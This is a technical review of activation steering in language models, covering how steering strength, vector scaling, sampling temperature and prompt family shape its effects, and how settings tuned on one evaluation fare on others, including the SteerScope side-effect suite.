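# Tuning an Intervention's Strength on One Evaluation and Testing It on Others

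## Interventions on a model and the settings that change their effect

An intervention on a language model is a deliberate change to its activations (the numbers it computes internally), components or weights, made to alter its behaviour. A popular kind is activation steering, which adds a vector to the activations while the model runs to push the output towards or away from some behaviour. Steering is appealing, according to Braun (2025) in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, because it usually needs less data than fine-tuning (further training that updates the weights), leaves the weights unchanged, and adds little computation at run time.

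An intervention on a model has settings that somebody has to choose. Suppose a researcher wants a chat model to stop agreeing with users who are wrong, a habit called sycophancy. She builds a steering vector, tries a few strengths on a set of multiple-choice questions, and finds that strength 4 works well at reducing this agreement. But the model's users will ask open-ended questions, some of them in other languages, and the model will answer with random sampling switched on. She can't tell yet whether strength 4 will work there, partly because the number 4 is hard to interpret without several other facts about her set-up.

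### Building a steering vector

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The numbers at any stage are called activations. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, so a vector added at layer 13 carries into all later layers. At the end, the model turns the total into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logits determine how probable each token is to come next.

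The usual recipe for the vector is a difference of means. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, illustrate it with code safety. Run the model on a set of prompts that show safe behaviour, record the activation at one chosen layer for each prompt, and average them to get μ₊. Do the same with malicious prompts to get μ₋. Then subtract:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

On a new prompt, add a multiple of v to the activation h at that layer:

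h ← h + αv

The multiplier α is the strength. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with a safe average of (3, 1) and a malicious average of (1, 2). Then v is (2, −1), and at strength 4, adding 4v changes a new activation from (10, 20) to (18, 16).

Averaging over many prompts should cancel out differences in topic, length and phrasing, but only if the two sets don't differ systematically in those features. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a dominant topic by drawing about 90% of their examples from a single cluster of topics. They built the vector with a method closely related to the difference of means. Its score on a steering benchmark fell from 0.565 to 0.306, and it pointed mostly in the direction of the topic (a cosine similarity of 0.849, where 1 would mean the same direction). The researcher's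 vector may therefore partly encode whatever her example questions were about, and more questions of the same sort might never reveal this.

The recipe also leaves open how to build each set and where to add the vector. Taimeskhanov and colleagues fill each set with 500 generated responses. Their negative set contains either text that shows the opposite trait or text the model produces from an empty prompt. They add the vector at every position of the input. *VERS* (2026), a method for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, adds a vector only at paragraph breaks in the reasoning. For its smallest model, it does so only from the 256th generated token onwards.

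### Strength, keep ratio, sampling and prompt family

At α = 0 the model is unchanged, so a run at 0 is the natural control. A negative α pushes the model in the opposite direction. The best value lies between values too small to have a visible effect and values large enough to ruin the text, and it varies by prompt.

The keep ratio is the share of dimensions, neurons or attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) that an intervention acts on. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) ranks the heads on a small calibration set and steers roughly the top quarter in each steered layer, a keep ratio of about 0.25. Other papers give the share they removed, so their figures need converting before they can be compared with keep ratios. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), which uses steering to leave a recognisable signature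 in a model's output, describes a vector as 99.7% sparse, which is a keep ratio of 0.003, or about 12 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3-8B.

Sampling covers everything that happens between the logits and the chosen token. Temperature, T, divides each logit z before the model's scores become probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

*The Token Not Taken* (2026), an account of randomness in AI agents, uses toy logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 for four tokens. The first token gets 64% of the probability at temperature T = 1, 87% at T = 0.5 and 45% at T = 2. Since T = 0 would mean dividing by zero, software usually treats it as greedy decoding, which takes the likeliest token every time or nearly every time. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p. With p = 0.8, in software that applies temperature first, the same logits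 leave one token to draw from at T = 0.5, two at T = 1 and three at T = 2. The seed is the number that starts the pseudo-random stream used for the draws. The same seed and the same sequence of draws give the same stream.

The sampling temperature T is not part of the intervention, but it changes how much the intervention affects the output. Steering changes the logits, which are then divided by T. If steering raises one token's logit by 1 relative to another's, the odds of sampling the first token rather than the second grow by a factor of 7.4 at T = 0.5 but only 1.6 at T = 2.

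Papers differ in the decoding settings they use. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) decodes greedily, so that any difference between two outputs comes from α alone. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) samples at T = 0.7 and top-p 0.9 and lists its seeds, seven for some experiments and two for others. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tests eleven strengths, all at T = 0.7 and top-p 0.9, so it doesn't show the effect of these strengths at other temperatures.

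A prompt family is a group of prompts that share a source, format, language or purpose. Even small format details, such as the order of answer options, can affect results. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy with two-option questions on which Gemma 2 27B, a Google model, had a 93% bias towards option A, so they had to show every question with the options in both orders. With only one order, a weaker bias towards A could have looked like a drop in sycophancy.

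Notation varies between papers. Strength is usually α, but it is s in *Delta-Crosscoder* and β in the attention-steering work on code, and *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), an evaluation suite for steering methods, calls it the steering factor. Taimeskhanov and colleagues use T for the length of the token sequence. In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), p is the probability that a given token position receives the vector, which is different from top-p and from a keep ratio. Here α always stands for strength and T for temperature.

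### What one unit of strength adds

Even after differences in notation are resolved, α = 4 may have very different effects in two papers. Kelkar and colleagues rescale every steering vector to length 1, then test strengths from −5,000 to 5,000 on Gemma 2 27B. On Qwen 3 32B they stop at 500 in either direction, because activations at the steered layer have a smaller norm (their length as vectors). A steering vector scaled to length 500 is small relative to an activation of length 10,000, but five times as long as an activation of length 100.

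The same coefficient can also have different effects at different layers of one model. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports an activation norm of about 75 at layer 22 of a 2-billion-parameter model and about 188 at layer 24. In that study, the strength of the intervention at a given coefficient scales with the norm, so the same coefficients pushed about 2.5 times harder at layer 24. The paper attributes the breakdown of the generated text to this increase. *Angular Steering* (2025) found that norms grow exponentially with depth in every model tested, at rates that differ even within one model family.

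The effect of a given strength also depends on the length of the vector. Some researchers add the difference of means unscaled, some scale it to length 1, and some scale it to the length of the activation. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a vision-language model, reports activation lengths of roughly 244 to 391 at the steered layers and difference-of-means lengths between 33 and 59. If we take 300 and 40 as example values from those ranges, a strength of 4 would add a vector of length 160 under the first convention, 4 under the second, and 1,200 under the third.

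| What one unit of α adds | Example | Length of the push at α = 4 | Push relative to the activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vector of length 1 | Kelkar and colleagues | 4 | 1.3% |
| The difference of means at its own length | Taimeskhanov and colleagues | 160 | 53% |
| A vector as long as the activation | *VERS* | 1,200 | 400% |

Conventions like these explain most of the difference between the strengths in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, which range from 8 to 14 on Llama and from 200 to 1,200 on Gemma.

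Uncorrected units can also produce a false finding. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered Qwen3 models of different sizes towards concepts such as Paris, using the same raw coefficient for every model. The effect appeared to grow steadily from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the kind of curve that people report as an emergent ability. But the raw vector ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation across models, with no clear relation to model size. When Wu and colleagues scaled the vector to a fraction of the activation norm and chose the layer and strength on separate concepts, the trend was no longer significant, though a moderate rise remains possible (slope +0.31 per doubling of size, 95% interval −0.11 to +0.73). The trend also disappeared when they corrected how they scored the effect or how they chose the layer and strength.

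The simplest remedy is to report the push relative to the activation. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, does so with

η = |α| · ‖v‖ / r

where ‖v‖ is the length of the vector after any rescaling and r is the average activation norm at that layer. An η of 0.2 means a push one fifth as long as a typical activation.

Activation norms can still vary widely around their average. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that norms within a layer are fairly uniform in Llama and Qwen from the middle layers on, but vary much more in Gemma, so a fixed vector there is a bigger relative push on some prompts than on others. Xenos and colleagues avoid this by scaling the push to each token's own activation. Activation size isn't always a sensible unit, however. *FearCaut-Qwen* rejects it because one unit would have been about seven times larger than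 any contrast in the data. Raj reports η but still has to choose a setting for each model separately. Using the same relative push makes two experiments comparable in dose but doesn't guarantee that their effects will be similar.

### Best setting, fixed setting, range of settings

An intervention's operating point is the specific combination of settings at which someone uses or judges it. For the researcher with the sycophancy problem, it might be strength 4 at layer 13, with every dimension kept, greedy decoding and two-option questions. The data she used to choose those settings are her calibration set. A test set is data she uses only to measure the result, not to choose the settings. "Does it work?" can mean three different questions, and papers often answer a different one from the one a reader has in mind.

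Xenos and colleagues mostly test whether an intervention works at its best setting. They run every method over the same grid of strengths and report the highest score. On their emotion and personality tests, a strength counts only if fluency and relevance both stay above 85%. This is a reasonable way to compare what methods can achieve, but it doesn't help much with deployment, where the strength has to be chosen before seeing users' prompts.

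Testing whether an intervention works at one setting fixed in advance requires calibration and test sets that don't overlap. Otherwise, the score will overstate how well the setting works. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) picks the best of 20 combinations of layer and strength on 72 questions that are also among its 285 evaluation questions, so about a quarter of the test questions were also used to choose the setting. Kelkar and colleagues use half their questions for tuning and half for testing, though they report that 12–15% of the test questions in each run also appeared in the tuning half of another run. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a stress test for steering methods, selects one strength per method on separate calibration data and never retunes it.

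Raj gives the most encouraging answer to this second question. For sycophancy, he built the vector from 900 questions, used another 300 to choose the layer and strength, then froze both and tested them on 300 more. He did the same for six other behaviours on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Across the 109 distinct settings this produced, steering moved the probability of the targeted answer by an average of 0.125 on the calibration questions and 0.124 on the test questions. A frozen strength can therefore keep almost all of its average effect on new prompts from the same family as the old ones.

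The same frozen interventions look much less dependable across different settings. When Raj built sycophancy vectors from one subject area and tested them on another with layer and strength unchanged, 14 of 16 conditions still shifted in the intended direction. But among the nine conditions with a clear effect in the original subject area, the median condition kept only 46.5% of that effect.

Results on open-ended answers were even less consistent. An AI judge scored the answers from 0 to 4 for how strongly they showed the behaviour. For sycophancy, the average was 2.29 without steering, 1.35 with negative steering and 2.77 with positive steering, as intended. For refusal, steering in either direction lowered the score. For hallucination, either direction raised it, from 1.86 to about 2.08. The exact figures should be treated with some caution because this part of the study used only 24 prompts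 per behaviour and nobody checked the judge against human ratings. Still, testing only on two-option questions would not have shown a researcher that a setting chosen to reduce hallucination might increase it in open-ended answers.

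## How the effect changes with strength, and why the best strength differs between prompts

A steering vector applied at the same strength can produce the wanted answer on some prompts and fail on others, because prompts differ in how strongly the model already favors a different answer. A strength that overcomes a small preference may be too low to overcome a large one.

### The gap that steering has to close

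Suppose the model has only two tokens to choose from, a target and an alternative. Let g be the target's logit minus the alternative's before steering, and let s be the amount that one unit of strength adds to this gap. The probability of the target is then

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(g + αs) / T))

The table takes s = 1 and compares a prompt with a gap of −2 to a prompt with a gap of −6.

| Strength α | g = −2, T = 1 | g = −2, greedy | g = −6, T = 1 | g = −6, greedy |
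|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 38% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 2.5 | 62% | 100% | 3% | 0% |
| 4 | 88% | 100% | 12% | 0% |
| 8 | 99.8% | 100% | 88% | 100% |

At strength 4 and T = 1, the target's probability is 88% when g = −2 but only 12% when g = −6. The harder prompt needs strength 8 to reach 88%. If the sycophancy researcher calibrates on questions with small gaps and her users ask questions with large ones, a strength of 4 will work well in her tests but have little effect on her users' questions. Testing on an equal mix of both kinds wouldn't help much, because the average would be 50%, which is far from the probability for either kind.

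Under greedy decoding, the intervention appears to have no effect until the gap changes sign, and then appears to succeed completely. With g = −2, strength 1.5 scores 0% under greedy decoding and 38% at T = 1, while strength 2.5 scores 100% and 62%. Someone who tests only with greedy decoding would reject 1.5 as useless and accept 2.5 as perfect, although at 2.5 the model would still give the unwanted answer 38% of the time when sampled at T = 1.

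In a real model, s varies between prompts as well, and on some prompts it is negative, so steering backfires. The two-token case leaves this out, but its larger omission is the damage that strong steering does. With only two tokens and a positive s, more strength always looks better, because there is no third token to turn the answer into nonsense.

### Why most tokens rise, peak and fall

Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse a heavily simplified model that keeps a full vocabulary. They divide the vocabulary into non-overlapping groups and treat each group as a concept. Their toy example has nine tokens: three lowercase letters, three capitals and three Greek letters. Each context, such as "aab", contains tokens from only one concept, but the next token can come from any concept. A token has one fixed probability after contexts of its own concept and a lower fixed probability after all other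 contexts.

The model has no attention or stacked layers. It stores one freely trained vector for each context and turns that vector into logits with a single matrix. The analysis assumes that training is perfect, meaning the model's probabilities match the training data exactly. The steering vector is the usual difference of means.

Under these assumptions, steering multiplies each token's probability by a factor that depends on α, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

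p_α(z) = p(z) · exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) · exp(αM(z′))

Here p(z) is the probability of token z before steering. M(z), the token's log-odds, is its average log-probability after the positive contexts used to build the vector, minus its average after the negative ones. Tokens of the target concept have a positive M, and all others have an M of zero or below. With two tokens, the formula reduces to the one in the previous example, with T = 1 and s equal to the difference between the tokens' M values.

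Four invented tokens show what happens. Suppose the target concept is joy, and the model is about to complete a sentence about somebody's mood.

| Strength α | "ecstatic" (M = 2) | "happy" (M = 1) | "okay" (M = 0) | "gloomy" (M = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 40% | 50% |
| 1 | 8% | 27% | 44% | 20% |
| 2 | 33% | 40% | 24% | 4% |
| 3 | 64% | 29% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 85% | 14% | 1% | under 0.1% |

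"Happy" is a target word, yet its probability falls after α = 2. The slope of each token's curve explains why:

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) · (M(z) − M̄(α))

M̄(α) is the average of M over the steered model's next-token probabilities. A token gains probability as long as its M is above this average. Steering moves probability towards tokens with high M, which raises the average until it passes the M of every token except those with the highest. "Happy" peaks at about α = 2.0, when the average reaches its M of 1, and "okay" peaks at about 0.7, when the average reaches its M of 0. Off-target tokens always peak before target tokens because their M is lower, so the average passes it first. "Ecstatic" has the highest M, so its probability rises throughout, while "gloomy" has the lowest, so its probability falls throughout.

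The peak moves with the context because the average starts at a different value. For example, a sadder sentence might have unsteered probabilities of 0.1% for "ecstatic", 0.9% for "happy", 19% for "okay" and 80% for "gloomy". With the same vector and values of M as before, "happy" now peaks at about α = 2.8. At α = 2, the two joyful words together have 72% of the probability in the original sentence but only 29% in the sadder one, which reaches 72% only at α = 3.

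### What the concept score hides

The total probability of the target concept never falls as α increases. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that it follows an S-shaped curve, and in the original sentence above it rises from 10% to 35%, 72%, 93% and 99%. A researcher who measures only how much joy the text contains would therefore choose the highest strength available. But at α = 4, "ecstatic" alone has 85% of the probability, and a model that writes "ecstatic" at nearly every opportunity isn't very useful. The useful range is lower, where target words are already likely and the model still has several words to choose from.

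For a concept that contains neither the highest-M nor the lowest-M tokens, the probability goes to zero under very strong steering in either direction. (The paper's prose describes this limit as a return to the unsteered value, but its formula and proof give zero.)

Damage to the model as a whole follows a different curve. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. For small strengths, the increase in cross-entropy is approximately

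ΔCE ≈ ½ · V · α²

where V is the variance of M over the possible next tokens, averaged over contexts. Doubling a small strength thus roughly quadruples the damage, while the shift towards the target only about doubles. This is a reason to expect mild steering to be cheap. The formula has no term that could make the change negative, because a perfectly trained model is already as good as it can be on its own training data and any push makes it worse. That doesn't mean steering harms every task, since users may want something other than a continuation of ordinary text.

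### Checks on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues looked for these shapes in eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, using twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. The rise and fall in individual tokens' probabilities appeared across models when they steered middle or late layers. When they steered early layers, the tokens that peaked or became dominant were less often related to the concept. The plots mostly show the eight tokens with the highest probability at α = 200, so they are weak evidence on whether off-target tokens peak earlier.

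Cross-entropy matched the theory best. On a million tokens of web text, it was lowest at α = 0 for every model and increased in either direction.

The prediction of an S-shaped concept curve held less often, and the paper describes it as "more often true than false". For each strength, a judge model labelled 32 completions of each of 12 prompts, counting the concept as present if any related word appeared, even in a senseless sentence. Curves for lying were messier than those for joy, and Llama 2 was less regular than other models. Some curves dipped because punctuation had become the most likely next token. When Gemma 3 1B was steered towards evil, the judge wrongly counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil at low strengths, and a stricter judge prompt removed most of the resulting early rise.

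Real models violate nearly all of these assumptions. Their contexts mix concepts, and few concepts correspond to a fixed list of words. They have many layers between the steered activation and the logits, and the tokens that dominate under strong steering are those with the highest M only when the vector is added at the final layer. Real models also normalise activations, rescaling them to a standard size before each stage. As α increases, the vector grows relative to the original activation, until almost nothing else is left after rescaling. The logits then approach the same values for every prompt, so under extreme steering the model's output hardly depends on the question, and cross-entropy levels off instead of rising forever.

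The theory gives good reasons to expect the effect to peak at a strength that differs between prompts. It can't supply the best α for a given model, but it does narrow the search. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the strength at which the output degenerates, then searching below it for the strength that produces the most of the target concept while keeping the loss of quality within a fixed limit.

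### Output quality in summaries

How much room that leaves depends on the behaviour. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered thirteen models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters as the models summarised chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They added the difference-of-means vector, without normalising it, at eleven strengths from −5 to 5, and usually tested each setting on 250 articles. Their quality checks included comparing the summaries with human-written ones and counting repeated word pairs.

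On Llama 8B, sentiment steering left the summaries' similarity to the reference summaries roughly unchanged at strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, and similarity fell steadily beyond that range. The range is wide enough to be useful because the tone of the summaries already shifted within it. With toxicity steering, quality dropped sharply above strength 1, but toxic language only appeared from strength 2, so no strength produced a fluent toxic summary. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which the vector could override only by pushing the activations far outside their normal range.

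As the steering got stronger, the summaries at first stayed fluent but contained invented facts that suited the steering, such as happy events that the article never mentioned. At higher strengths they broke down into repeated words. Someone choosing a strength with only a fluency check would catch the repetition but miss the invented facts. Steering content, such as sentiment, produced more invented facts than steering style, such as readability. Quality fell less in larger models, but it fell substantially in every model beyond a strength of 2 in either direction.

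Changing the prompt also changed how much steering was needed. On Gemma 12B, moving the average sentiment to about 0.5 in either direction took a strength of about 1.5 with a neutral prompt, but only 0.5 when the prompt also asked for that tone. This is expected from the logit-gap example, because the instruction closes part of the gap and the vector needs to close only the rest. A strength tuned under one instruction may therefore be far too high under another.

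### Output quality in honesty and compassion steering

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) used steering to counteract harmful instructions. They told Llama 3.3 70B to hide a mistake or to be dismissive towards somebody in distress, then steered it towards honesty or compassion. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for honesty or compassion, and separately for coherence. One unit of strength was the distance between the average good example and the average bad example along the steering direction.

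The best fixed strength was 4 for honesty and 2 for compassion. At these strengths, honesty rose from 24 to 75, compared with 93 for the model with an honest instruction, and coherence fell from 94 to 89. Compassion rose from 25 to 78, close to the 81 of the model with a compassionate instruction, and coherence barely changed. But when compassion steering used strength 4, the best setting for honesty, the average answer grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000.

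Coherence scores did not reflect a serious loss of knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the model's accuracy fell from 82% to about 69% at the chosen honesty strength and to about 75% at the chosen compassion strength. With stronger compassion steering, it fell below 25%, the score expected from random guessing.

The trait scores are also somewhat inflated, because Herbster and colleagues searched up to 80 layers and five strengths and reported the winning combinations' scores from that same search. All of these runs used a single temperature (0.6), top-p value (0.9) and seed.

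### Letting the strength adapt

If the best strength differs between prompts, a natural response is to set it separately for each prompt. In the two-option example, the gap has to end at 2 to reach 88% at T = 1, so the ideal strength is (2 − g)/s, which is 4 when g = −2, 8 when g = −6, and 0 when g = 2. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also conclude from their moving peaks that the strength should vary, though they leave the design of such a rule to future work. Nobody knows g and s for a new prompt, so practical rules estimate the necessary correction from the activations.

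Herbster and colleagues propose a rule called Steer-to-Target-Projection, which works as follows:

1. Generate good and bad answers to 50 training scenarios and record the average activation for each answer at one layer.
2. Train a simple classifier to separate the good activations from the bad. This gives a direction and a boundary, m, along it.
3. Measure how far along the direction each good example lies, a number called its projection. Compute the mean, μ, and the standard deviation, σ, of these projections.
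4. Set a target, μ + ασ.
5. While the model runs, compute the projection of every token. If it is at or above m, leave the token alone. If it is below m, push it along the direction until it reaches the target.

Suppose m = 0, μ = 3, σ = 1 and α = 2, so the target is 5. A token at −4 gets a push of 9, a token at −1 gets a push of 6, and a token at 1 gets none.

The rule still contains an α, which now sets how far beyond the average good example to push. The best values were 24 for compassion and 36 for honesty, and 36 was the largest value in the search. With α = 36, the target in the example becomes 39, and the rule pushes the tokens at −4 and −1 by 43 and 40. When α is this high, the rule mainly affects which tokens get pushed and hardly varies the size of the push, unless projections are spread over tens of standard deviations.

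A second rule, Steer-to-Mirror-Projection, varies the push much more. It moves each token below the boundary by 2α times its distance from the boundary, so at α = 1 a token at −4 moves to 4. The table compares both rules with a fixed push on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Behaviour | Rule | Best α | Trait score | Coherence | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Fixed push | 4 | 75 | 89 | about −13 |
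| Honesty | Target | 36 | 77 | 87 | about −16 |
| Honesty | Mirror | 4 | 62 | 89 | about −3 |
| Compassion | Fixed push | 2 | 78 | 87 | about −7 |
| Compassion | Target | 24 | 75 | 91 | about −4 |
| Compassion | Mirror | 3 | 71 | 95 | about 0 |

The mirror rule protects the model's knowledge best but restores less of the trait. When steering for honesty, the target rule does worse on MMLU than the fixed push, even though it is meant to leave harmless text alone. This happens because, on Llama, ordinary exam questions fall near or below the line that separates honest from dishonest answers in the training scenarios, so the rule corrects text that has nothing wrong with it. The original problem therefore recurs, since a threshold that suits the calibration prompts misfires on a different family of prompts.

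Steering also requires choosing a layer and which tokens to steer. The best layer on Llama was 26 for honesty and 29 for compassion. On Qwen3.6-27B it was 32 for both, which is deeper relative to the model's number of layers, so Herbster and colleagues conclude that every new model needs its own search. Token position matters even more. With the target rule, honesty reached 77 when they steered all tokens, including the prompt, but only 42 when they steered the response alone.

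The chosen settings transferred to at least one new test, MASK, a benchmark that checks whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. With the settings unchanged, Llama's honesty score on MASK rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with the target rule, 75.5% with the mirror rule and 77.1% with the fixed push. This is good evidence for the steering direction but much weaker evidence for adapting the strength, because the fixed push scored between the two adaptive rules.

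Other comparisons are similarly mixed. Braun and colleagues switched steering off for any token already further along the direction than the average positive example. On Gemma 4B, this reduced the damage to summaries but also weakened control. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) compared two adaptive policies with a fixed push applied to only one or five tokens, starting at the end of the prompt. Across five tasks on OLMo 3 7B, the adaptive policies sometimes gave stronger control, but they didn't consistently improve both control and task accuracy over the short push.

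Limiting how long steering lasts may therefore achieve much of what adaptive strength is meant to, with a simpler rule, but it doesn't remove the need for tuning either. Zhu and Zhu chose the strength of their additive push from just four values (0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10). In their main test of duration, they required the model to keep at least 80% of its unsteered capability score. They found that the best duration and strength depend on the task.

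## SteerScope: a strength chosen on one score and tested on capabilities, safety and other languages

A strength that does best on one score may still damage abilities that the score doesn't measure. SteerScope, the evaluation suite that *Does Steering Break Your Model?* introduced in October 2026, checks for this. It selects strengths with a score that several recent steering papers report, then tests the steered model on capabilities, safety and other languages.

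### The AxBench score

The score comes from a benchmark. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on hundreds of concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The model has to answer an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then gives the answer three marks of 0, 1 or 2: C for how clearly the concept appears, R for how relevant the answer is to the instruction, and F for fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

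Score = 3 / (1/C + 1/R + 1/F)

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, slightly below the ordinary average of 1.67. If any mark is 0, the score is 0. A fluent, relevant answer that leaves out the concept therefore scores 0, and so does nonsense about the Golden Gate Bridge.

The formula treats the three marks alike, so a gain in one can offset a loss in another. A fluent answer scores 1.5 whether C = 1 and R = 2 or C = 2 and R = 1. Choosing a strength by this score may produce a model that talks about the concept more but answers the question less well. The score also doesn't measure knowledge, mathematics, bias or safety.

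For each method and concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on ten instructions, chose the strength that scored best on five of them, and reported its score on the other five. Prompting scored highest of all the methods. On Gemma-2-2B, it scored 0.731, while DiffMean, the benchmark's name for the difference-of-means vector, scored 0.178 when applied at layer 20. On Gemma-2-9B, the scores were 1.075 and 0.322. For every steering method, relevance fell steadily as strength rose.

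Newer methods score higher than prompting on this measure. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, noticed that a prompt changes the activations much at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Their method, A-PSR, learns to imitate this pattern in every layer, and it scored 0.871 and 1.120 on the two models. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, trained a network called FLAS that takes a description of the concept and moves the activation in three small steps. It scored 1.025 and 1.185 with one strength for all concepts. However, it was tested on a different sample of concepts from the one used for the prompting scores.

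Heyman and Vandeputte looked at the three marks separately and found that A-PSR's whole advantage came from expressing the concept more. On the smaller model, its answers also became noticeably less relevant.

### What SteerScope measures

SteerScope covers 23 methods on the instruction-tuned versions of the same two Gemma models. Nineteen of the methods edit activations:

- Eight compute their edit from recorded activations or ready-made features, as DiffMean does.
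- Nine train an edit for each concept, as A-PSR does.
- Two, FLAS and HyperSteer, train a shared network that produces an edit from a description of the concept.

The other four are a prompt that a language model writes for each concept, a fixed prompt with the concept's name filled in, full fine-tuning, and LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training only small added matrices. There is also a random control, which applies DiffMean after shuffling the examples between the two sets.

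SteerScope takes 15 measurements of each method. One, the concept mark (C), represents the intended effect. Eleven measure side effects, which the table lists, and three measure how well the intended effect holds in other languages, with less training data and with different training examples.

| Test | What counts as a side effect |
|---|---|
| Relevance mark | Answers stray from the instruction |
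| Fluency mark | Text becomes awkward, broken or repetitive |
| MMLU | Fewer correct answers to exam questions |
| SuperGLUE | Lower scores on eight language-understanding tasks |
| MATH | Fewer correct answers to the easiest level of problems |
| IFEval | More failures to follow instructions that a program can check |
| TruthfulQA | Fewer true answers when the alternative is false |
| BBQ (two scores) | More social bias, with or without enough information to answer |
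| JailbreakBench (two scores) | More unsafe answers to harmful requests, or more refusals of harmless ones |

To combine the eleven, the SteerScope team divide each loss by the length of that test's scale and take the average:

Composite side effect = (1/11) · Σ (loss on test j / length of scale j)

If relevance falls from 1.9 to 1.5 on its two-point scale, it contributes a loss of 0.2. If MMLU accuracy falls from 60% to 55%, it contributes 0.05. An improvement counts as a negative loss.

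The team then ran most of the adjustable methods at 14 strengths each, from 0.2 to 5 for DiffMean and A-PSR. They ran FLAS at five strengths, from 1 to 3. Both prompts and three of the trained methods had a single setting. Some results use all the strengths tested. For the others, the team chose, for each method, the strength with the highest average AxBench score over all the evaluated concepts and their English prompts. They kept that strength when they changed the language or the training data.

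SteerScope uses one strength for every concept, which is stricter than AxBench's procedure of tuning each concept separately. But its selection is looser in another way, because it chose the strength on all the English evaluation data instead of holding half back. SteerScope acknowledges that this may make the chosen settings look too good. The bias is probably small, since each average covers about 5,000 answers and chance should move that average by only a few hundredths of a point. The bias favours methods with an adjustable strength over prompts, which have no strength to select.

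### Results across all strengths

The team plotted the concept mark against the composite side effect for every method and strength, so the main result doesn't depend on the selected strengths. On both models, no activation steering method expressed the concept more than the tailored prompt did without also causing larger composite side effects. Concept expression and side effects both generally rose with strength. Trained edits usually balanced the two better than edits computed from recorded activations, perhaps because training penalises edits that spoil the text and the difference-of-means method does not.

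This is a narrower claim than "prompting is better than steering". The tailored prompt is a single point on the plot, and some steering methods reach higher concept scores. Someone who needs a very strong effect and can accept the damage may still prefer steering. Malicious users can also sometimes override prompts with their own instructions, a known weakness that the tests leave out.

The result also depends on counting many side effects. Heyman and Vandeputte compared A-PSR with prompting on personality traits in two Llama models and one Qwen model, adjusting A-PSR's strength until the steered answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. The steered answers then expressed the traits slightly more on both Llama models (92.5 against 91.5, and 96.4 against 95.7) and much more on Qwen (83.9 against 71.6). These models and behaviours differ from SteerScope's, so the two studies don't contradict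 each other. But a researcher who matched only coherence would conclude that steering works better than prompting.

The composite weights its components equally, but few users care equally about grade-school mathematics and unsafe answers. The team therefore drew a million random sets of weights and checked, for each set, whether any other method had both a higher concept score and a lower composite than the tailored prompt.

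| How the weights were drawn | Gemma-2-2B: prompt unbeaten | Gemma-2-9B: prompt unbeaten |
|---|---|---|
| Close to equal | 100% | 100% |
| Any combination equally likely | 99.83% | 99.92% |
| Mostly on a few tests | 88.61% | 92.07% |

So the finding is robust for someone who cares about most of the tests, but less so for someone who cares about only one or two. These percentages describe the range of possible weights, not the probability that the finding is true. Every draw uses the same measured scores, so repeating the draws can't detect errors in those scores.

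Whatever the weights, an average doesn't show how the changes are spread across the tests. A composite of 0.12 could mean that all eleven tests got worse by 12% of their scales, or that two got worse by 66% and nine stayed the same. Losses and gains can also cancel. If steering makes a model refuse more of everything, it gives fewer harmful answers but refuses more harmless requests, so the composite may barely change. Researchers with a particular use in mind should look at the separate curves.

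It's also unclear how far the result extends beyond these two models, which are both small and from the same family. All the single-layer methods act at layer 20, which is about 77% of the way through the smaller model but only 48% of the way through the larger one. That choice probably hurts some methods. In AxBench, DiffMean scored 0.297 at layer 10 of the smaller model and 0.178 at layer 20. Prompting still scored much higher, at about 0.7.

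### Why weak steering sometimes helped

At low strengths, some methods improved scores unrelated to the target. To test whether any small disturbance would help, the SteerScope team ran MMLU on the smaller model with the steering directions reversed. Gains from some of the interventions disappeared or became losses, which suggests that those gains depended on the direction of steering.

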